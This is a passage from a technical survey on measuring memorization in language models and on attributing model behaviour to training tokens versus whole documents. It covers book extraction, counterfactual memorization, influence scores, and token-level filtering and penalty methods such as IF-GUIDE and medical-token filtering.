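The figures in the bottom row are minimums, because the search can miss some continuations. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages passed the threshold only when near-copies were counted. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero, because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 that the sampling method allowed. Sometimes the only difference was a space after a dash. A single unlikely token can therefore make a passage look entirely unmemorized even when the model reproduces almost all of it.

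### Extracting passages from books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated passage probabilities throughout 200 books for 14 open-weight models. They counted a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.001. This threshold is demanding because it requires a geometric mean probability of about 0.87 per token, the same as in passage B.

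Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the Books3 collection could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B. But passages extracted from the model covered nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* book, which are both in the collection. Coverage of the novel *Sandman Slim*, also in the collection, was below 0.4% for every model. An average over the collection hides these differences, much as an average over a document hides a few tokens with high values.

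High probabilities for separate passages don't guarantee that a model can generate them in sequence. In this case, however, Cooper and colleagues generated an almost exact copy of the *Harry Potter* book from a prompt of a few words. They used beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at each step, and inserted the next chapter heading whenever the output would otherwise have ended.

A high probability also doesn't show which document the model learned from. Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues extracted a few passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. The passages were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

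### Memorized or merely predictable

A capable model can sometimes complete a passage it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training text with similar text published after training ended. For a book, they take a newer one by the same author, remove quotations from older sources, and use the highest probability the model assigns to any remaining passage as the threshold for memorization.

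For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$, far below 0.001. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages that could be reliably extracted within 100,000 attempts. The threshold for this book, $10^{-21}$, corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.38 per token. The model can therefore show clear signs of having seen a passage and still be very unlikely to reproduce it.

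This comparison provides better evidence of memorization than a passage's probability alone. It still depends on how well the two books match, since the older one might be easier to predict even without memorization.

### Memorization as influence on oneself

Counterfactual memorization asks what a particular document contributed. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document $x$ as

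$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}[M(x)\mid x\text{ in training}]-\mathbb{E}[M(x)\mid x\text{ not in training}]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly given the true preceding text. The averages are over models trained on different random subsets of the data. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three datasets, each model on a quarter of the documents. They could then score every document by comparing the models trained on it with the models that were not.

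Replacing $M(x)$ with the accuracy on another document gives the influence of $x$ on that document, so counterfactual memorization is a document's influence on itself, or self-influence. The influence function estimates a similar quantity from gradients, with the loss in place of accuracy:

$$I(x,x)=\sum_t\sum_u g_u^{\top}H^{-1}g_t$$

The same document now supplies both the rows and the columns of the influence table. Cells on the diagonal estimate how much training on a token helps the model predict that token, and the other cells estimate how much training on one token helps it predict another.

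Documents with low self-influence, or memorization scores, had little influence on any other text, but a high score did not guarantee influence. One news article scored 0.378 and had the same influence on an identical copy outside the training data. An article about a turkey recall scored 0.209 but had an influence of only 0.036 on another report of the same event. Many of the highest-scoring documents were tables, text in capitals or foreign-language text, which contained little that would help with other text.

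Text repeated in the training data tends to score lower on counterfactual memorization but is easier to extract. Among about 38,000 news articles with near-copies in the training data, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-copies and the memorization score. Leaving out one copy makes little difference when the model can learn from the others. By contrast, Hayes and colleagues extracted phone numbers more often when the numbers appeared more times in the training data. *Memory Dial* (2026), which measures memorization by the loss on the rest of a passage, found that sequences of common tokens were the easiest to memorize.

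### A score for each token

Zhang and colleagues average over all of a document's tokens, so a memorized phone number in a long essay would barely change its score. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, use a related measure that works token by token. They split a dataset into random halves, train one model on each, and compare the probabilities that the two models give to each token:

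$$\text{TRA}_t=\log p_{\text{trained on this half}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{trained on the other half}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

They call this the target reference advantage. Anything both models could learn, such as the usual format of a phone number, largely cancels out, and the remainder is mostly specific to one half of the data.

Suppose the ten tokens of a phone number each have an advantage of 3, and the other 290 tokens in the essay have an advantage of 0. The average over the essay is only 0.1, even though the whole phone number has become $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, times as probable. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore measure the advantage on only the sensitive words.

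The method needs two models instead of hundreds, but it compares halves of a dataset rather than training with and without one document. If a detail occurs in only one record, the advantage probably comes from that record. If it occurs in several records in the same half, the score can't separate their effects.

### Frequent phrases and wrong tokens

STIM, a method from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, uses "memorization" in a looser sense. It asks whether the model prefers tokens that often occur in similar surroundings in its training data. For each token in a written-out chain of reasoning, it takes the model's 20 likeliest candidates and calculates the rank correlation between their probabilities and their frequencies in the corpus. The frequencies come from three sources:

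- **Local:** how often each candidate follows the words immediately before it.
- **Mid-range:** how often it occurs with the most influential words in the answer so far.
- **Long-range:** how often it occurs with the most influential words in the question.

The source with the highest correlation counts as dominant. In one example, the model was counting fruit in a list and wrongly wrote that a name was "appearing 5 times". The token "5" had a local score of 0.81, a mid-range score of 0.24 and a long-range score of 0.03. The local score was high because "appearing 5" is common in the corpus.

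Li, Chen and colleagues tested OLMo 2 13B on word problems, calculations, counting and capitalizing book titles. They also made harder versions of these tasks with rarer inputs or unusual formats, such as numbers in base 2. One AI model identified the first faulty step in each wrong answer, and another identified the wrong tokens in that step.

| Task | Wrong tokens with a dominant local source | In the rarer versions | Steps in which the highest-scoring token was wrong | Expected by chance |
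|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 67% | 47% | 46% | 16% |
| Calculations | 52% | 44% | 41% | 21% |
| Counting | 52% | 66% | 21% | 10% |
| Capitalization | 65% | 65% | 17% | 10% |

The last two columns show that a high score is a useful warning sign, though the highest-scoring token was wrong less than half the time on every task. The evidence that local memorization causes the errors is weaker. One of the three sources must score highest, even if all three scores are low, and the shares cover only wrong tokens. If local scores are also highest for most correct tokens, they don't explain the errors.

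The correlation could also arise without memorization, since a good language model should generally give common continuations higher probabilities. STIM doesn't identify a training document or test how the model's output would change without it.

### Does recalling one word predict the next?

In *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how correct words add up to a memorized passage. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 9,723 medical questions and answers, then gave it the first 100 characters of each example and counted how many words it got right before its first mistake.

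The mutual information between correctness at one position and at earlier positions was low, meaning that knowing whether the earlier words were correct did little to reduce uncertainty about the current one. If correctness is independent across positions, the chance of getting several words right in a row is the product of the chances at each position, as in the earlier exact-match calculation.

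Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that testing isolated tokens is not enough and that researchers should assess full sequences, because recalling one token gives little assurance that the model will recall the next. This is good advice, but if recall were truly independent from token to token, multiplying the token results would predict the average passage result quite well. Passage tests are most necessary when recall is not independent and errors cluster in certain passages.

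Low mutual information is also weak evidence of independence when correct words are rare. If the model gets a word right in 5% of examples, the mutual information can't exceed 0.29 bits, however strongly that word depends on the earlier ones. Most runs of correct words in this experiment were short, so a similar limit may have applied.

The averages still didn't show the worst cases. The longest run of correct words exceeded ten by the tenth pass through the data, while the average training loss was still above 1.0. That run eventually reached 16 words. But a long run doesn't necessarily mean that the example was special. If every word had an independent 56% chance of being correct, the longest run among 9,723 examples would still be about 16 words.

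### Which measures point to a document

Only some of these measures help to trace memorized text to its source:

| Measure | What it compares | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reproduction or passage probability | The model's predictions with the passage | Text, but not which copy the model learned from |
| Comparison with unseen text | The passage's probability with that of similar new text | Text that the model probably saw, perhaps as a near-copy |
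| Counterfactual memorization | Models trained with and without a document | The document's own contribution |
| Target reference advantage | Models trained on different halves of the data | The half responsible, or one record if the detail is unique |
| STIM | Token probabilities with corpus frequencies | Common word patterns, but no document |

Counterfactual memorization is the most direct measure for data attribution. The model may still be able to recite a text with a low score, though, because it may have learned the text from other copies.

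### When tokens and passages give opposite verdicts

Longer passages can provide stronger evidence of memorization even when the model is less certain of their individual tokens. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from later articles it had never seen. Greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of ten-token continuations from the training data and about 1.8% from the unseen articles. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

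They then set a separate probability threshold for each length so that only about 0.1% of unseen continuations would pass. After subtracting this false-positive rate, they classified 1.06% of the short continuations and 2.64% of the long ones as memorized. A small increase in probability at each of 50 tokens can compound into a passage probability that ordinary predictability doesn't explain.

Token accuracy may not show such an advantage at all. Suppose that without its training document, each token in passage B would have had a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.87. Each would still be the model's most likely prediction, so token accuracy would be 100% either way and counterfactual memorization, as Zhang and colleagues measure it, would be zero. Yet training on the document would have raised the probability of the whole passage from about $8\times10^{-12}$ to 0.001.

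Token measures are better at finding a short secret in an otherwise ordinary document. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on student essays, invented job applications and medical cases. Average loss on held-out text reached its minimum first, and memorization of the sensitive details kept rising until training had lasted about ten times as long. Stopping at that minimum prevented much of the memorization, but it helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details, because these details have little effect on average loss.

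## Acting on tokens instead of whole documents

If a model learned an unwanted behavior from a few tokens, a developer should be able to change how the model trains on those tokens and keep the rest of each document. That should work about as well as removing the documents, and the model would lose less of the other things it learns from them.

The options differ in the weight $w_t$ that each token gets in the training loss:

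$$L=-\sum_t w_t\,\log p(z_t\mid z_{<t})$$

Ordinary training gives every token a loss weight of 1, and removing a document sets the weights of all its tokens to 0. Loss masking sets only the chosen tokens' weights to 0, so the model isn't trained to predict them but still sees them as context. A negative weight trains the model to make a token less likely.

Acting on individual tokens instead of whole documents could preserve a lot of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measured medical content in a collection of educational web pages. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. A document classifier labeled 18% of the documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing those documents would discard as much other text as medical text, and would still leave medical tokens in the remaining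 documents.

### Finding the tokens behind toxic output

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, used influence scores to choose the tokens, but first tried removing whole sequences. They trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a billion tokens of web text, cut into sequences of 2,048 tokens, and scored each sequence's influence using the average gradient of many toxic completions as the query. Then they removed the most influential sequences and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but worsened perplexity (the exponential of the average token loss) by 21%.

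The high-scoring sequences often contained punctuation and common words such as "the", which have nothing to do with toxicity. Toxic completions contain commas too, so text that teaches the model where commas go gets credit for them. To cancel this, Coalson and colleagues used a contrast, as Sindlinger and colleagues did for facts and grammar. They subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic completions and scored each training token separately:

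$$S_t=-(\bar g_{\text{tox}}-\bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top}H^{-1}g_t$$

Here $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of toxic and non-toxic completions.

Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens still didn't work well in early tests, so they added a selection procedure:

1. Flag the 1% of tokens with the highest scores.
2. Rank documents by how many flagged tokens they contain and by the sum of those tokens' scores, combining the two with a harmonic mean.
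3. Go down the ranking, selecting each flagged token and its immediate neighbors, until the selection reaches 2% of all the training tokens.

Training then gives the selected tokens a weight of −1. The method still relies on documents because its second step favors those with many flagged tokens, since isolated high scores are often spurious. Top-k pooling, by contrast, is meant to keep isolated high-scoring tokens from being overlooked.

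### Which part of the method did the work

To measure toxicity, Coalson and colleagues generated 25 short completions for each prompt and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic completion, as judged by a classifier called Detoxify. These are the results for a 410-million-parameter model:

| Training method | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
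|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.5% | 20.8 | 47.6% |
| Remove sequences with banned words | 42.4% | 20.6 | 47.1% |
| Remove sequences that Detoxify flags | 33.4% | 20.6 | 46.4% |
| IF-GUIDE (penalize the selected tokens) | 8.5% | 21.9 | 46.2% |
| Mask the selected tokens instead | 26.3% | 20.8 | 48.2% |
| Penalize top-scoring tokens, with no contrast or selection procedure | 43.4% | 21.0 | 48.1% |
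| Penalize whole sequences chosen by Detoxify | 21.1% | 88.4 | 16.9% |

No run switches from tokens to documents while keeping everything else the same. The last row comes closest, but it also replaces influence scores with a toxicity classifier. A proper comparison would sum the contrast scores over each sequence and then mask or penalize whole sequences. With the same 2% limit, it would affect about 9,800 of the 490,000 sequences. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from scoring tokens.

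Scoring tokens was not enough by itself. Without the contrast and the selection procedure, penalizing the top-scoring tokens did no better than removing sequences that contained banned words.

The last row shows why a penalty needs precise targets. Penalizing whole sequences trained the model against all the ordinary words in them, and perplexity more than quadrupled. A document score would therefore be of little use for this kind of training, even if it correctly identified the most harmful documents.

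Masking comes closer than the penalty to testing attribution, because it shows what happens when the model doesn't learn to predict the selected tokens. It cut the share of prompts with a toxic completion by more than half without increasing perplexity. The penalty cut it much further, but training against an insult makes that insult less likely regardless of where the model learned it. The extra reduction is therefore little evidence about the source of the behavior. In their conference slides, Coalson and colleagues call filtering the selected tokens ineffective, which seems too harsh given that masking worked better than both ways of removing sequences.

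They also varied the model that computed the scores. Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model would take 145 hours on one graphics processor, while the 160-million-parameter model, with some other shortcuts, took 7.5. Switching the scoring model changed the toxicity results by at most 4.5 percentage points, yet the tokens selected using any two models overlapped by only about 45% on average. Chance overlap would be about 2%, so the selections probably contain similar kinds of text. But if different selections work about equally well, the behavior probably doesn't depend on any particular selected token.

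Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify both to select the toxic queries and to score the results, which could overstate the method's benefit. A second classifier, designed to detect subtler toxicity such as stereotyping, showed a smaller but still large reduction for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, from 56.3% of prompts to 23.0%. Fluency fell more for the larger models. Perplexity rose from 17.8 to 23.0 for the Llama model, which the researchers attribute to the small training set. When they applied the penalty while fine-tuning existing models, perplexity rose by at most 6.5%.

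### Filtering the same topic by token and by document

Rathi and Radford provide a much closer comparison of the two units. They tried to keep medical knowledge, a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of a model while preserving related subjects, especially biology.

They needed medical labels for individual tokens, which people rarely produce by hand. They took a sparse autoencoder trained on an existing language model and had an AI model pick out the roughly 600 features with medical descriptions. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole training set.

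The document classifier used the same underlying network and the same 128,000 documents, with labels from Claude Sonnet 4. Rathi and Radford varied how strict each classifier was, filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained 521-million-parameter models on the filtered data. At the same loss on medical text, which filtering was meant to raise, the token-filtered models consistently had a lower loss on biology.

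Token filtering's advantage over document filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens with a blank marker left the model predicting medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with an estimated 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the estimate was about a 30th.

These two factors don't compare the filters at an equal loss to biology, because each classifier ran at its own best threshold. The larger factor also appears to depend on extrapolation. Computation in these training runs should grow with roughly the square of model size, so the smallest model, with 61 million parameters, would have used about 1/900 as much computation as the largest.

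Tests of the models' abilities support the same conclusion. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the models answered health questions in their own words, the token-filtered ones were correct at most a tenth as often as the ordinary model. One of them, asked how adults get botulism, gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Document filtering had a milder effect on these answers.

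Token filtering slightly lowered scores on questions about biology, which is closely related to the filtered category of medicine, but not on other sciences or the humanities. Stricter filters hurt performance on everything. Some of this loss comes from how Rathi and Radford defined medicine. They included human physiology and virology, which biology students also need, and filtering smaller units of text can't remove that overlap between the subjects.

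The labels came from a subject-matter classifier, and the study used no influence scores. It therefore shows that acting on tokens can be more precise than acting on documents, but it does not show that token attribution is correct. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some tokens may improve medical ability without containing medical knowledge, and that their classifier would miss them. Grammar experiments by Dai and colleagues suggest this concern is real, since sentences without a construction helped models learn it. Rathi and Radford propose filtering by influence as a next step.

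Filtering individual tokens doesn't require token-level labels. They also trained token classifiers by giving every token the label of its sentence or whole document. Filters based on these classifiers were only slightly worse, although the gap widened with model size.

### Masking noisy tokens in fine-tuning data

So far the aim has been to remove an ability. Yang, Lin and colleagues tried to improve one in *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets* (2026), by masking tokens that they considered useless for fine-tuning. Their method, XTF, masks a token in the answer if it meets any of these conditions:

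- The model pays unusually little attention to it.
- The model already gives it a probability above 95%.
- Its embedding is far from the average for the task.

They fine-tuned models from three families, with up to 14 billion parameters, in ten different settings:

| Average accuracy | Math | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.1% | 30.4% |
| Filter whole examples | 41.4% | 31.4% |
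| Select tokens by change in loss, as in *RHO-1* | 40.5% | 33.5% |
| Select tokens with an earlier method, Token Cleaning | 41.0% | 33.7% |
| XTF | 45.7% | 37.1% |

XTF did best on average, but filtering whole examples beat the other two token-level methods on math. The filtering criterion evidently matters at least as much as the unit. The whole-example filter used a different criterion from XTF, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit either.

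An ablation on six model-task pairs tested the three conditions alone and in combination. Average accuracy was 30.7% with no masking, between 32.0% and 34.5% with one condition, and between 36.1% and 36.9% with two. With all three, the six individual scores average 40.9%, although the printed average is 40.1%. Each condition seems to contribute, though adding conditions also masks more tokens.

Of the single conditions, masking tokens that the model already predicts confidently was the most effective. This is surprising because the factor $1-p$ makes their gradients small, so masking them should barely change the direction of an update. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning software often averages the loss over the remaining tokens, so masking half the tokens would double the weight of each of the others. If so, a higher learning rate with no masking might achieve some of the same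 improvement.

### Why the surrounding text still matters

IF-GUIDE's results depended heavily on how many neighbors of each flagged token it also penalized. For the 410-million-parameter model, 43% of prompts led to a toxic completion when the penalty covered only the flagged tokens, and 9% when it also covered one neighbor on each side. With two neighbors on each side, the share rose to 45%, which Coalson and colleagues attribute to penalizing extra harmless words.

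Adding neighbors also raised the number of penalized tokens. The flagged tokens made up 1% of the data, or 10 million tokens, while the limit was 20 million. But a run that included neighbors and stopped at 5 million tokens reached 28%, so the larger number can't be the whole explanation.

Another possible reason is the one-token offset in position scores. The formula in *IF-GUIDE* uses the loss on each token, but the software builds on the EK-FAC method of Grosse and colleagues, which usually assigns a token score to the position before the predicted word. If the software computed scores by position, the penalty would fall on the word before an insult and miss the insult itself unless it also covered the next word. Part of the apparent importance of context would then come from how the scores are aligned.

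Rathi and Radford give clearer evidence that context matters, because they compared masking medical tokens with replacing them with the blank marker. Only masking keeps these tokens in the model's input while it learns to predict the words around them. They then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until each predicted it as well as an ordinary model. This took about four times as much text after replacement as after masking.

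The model had apparently still learned something useful about medicine from the masked tokens. A score that measures a token only as a prediction target doesn't include this effect. Replacing the tokens removes more of their influence, but it also leaves gaps in text the developer wanted to keep. Single-token scores are a poor guide to what those gaps will do, because the effects of changing several input tokens don't simply add up.

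### When the document remains the practical unit

Some decisions apply to a whole document, regardless of how much each token contributes. If an author withdraws consent for an essay, a developer who masks its most influential sentences is still using the essay. Masking all of it isn't enough either if the text stays in the model's context during training. The developer has to remove the document and any copies of it, including copies with low influence scores.

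Licenses also normally cover a whole work, and records of source, date and terms usually apply to a whole file or web page. A token score can't show whether the developer was allowed to use the text. Token scores could help set priorities, for example by showing which of a thousand unlicensed documents would reduce performance the most if removed, but the developer would first have to add up the scores for each document.

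Summed token scores suit a developer who wants to divide a payment among authors according to their influence on a model's answers, because the documents' shares add up to the total. Top-k scores don't add up this way, and they would credit a document for its ten most helpful tokens even if its other tokens canceled their effect. Near-copies are a problem for all of these scores, because removing just one copy may barely change the model's answers.

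A single document can also contain the work of several people. If a review quotes a poem in full and the model learned the poem from it, a document score would credit the reviewer. Adding up the token scores over the quoted lines would credit the poet, if someone has recorded where the quotation begins and ends.
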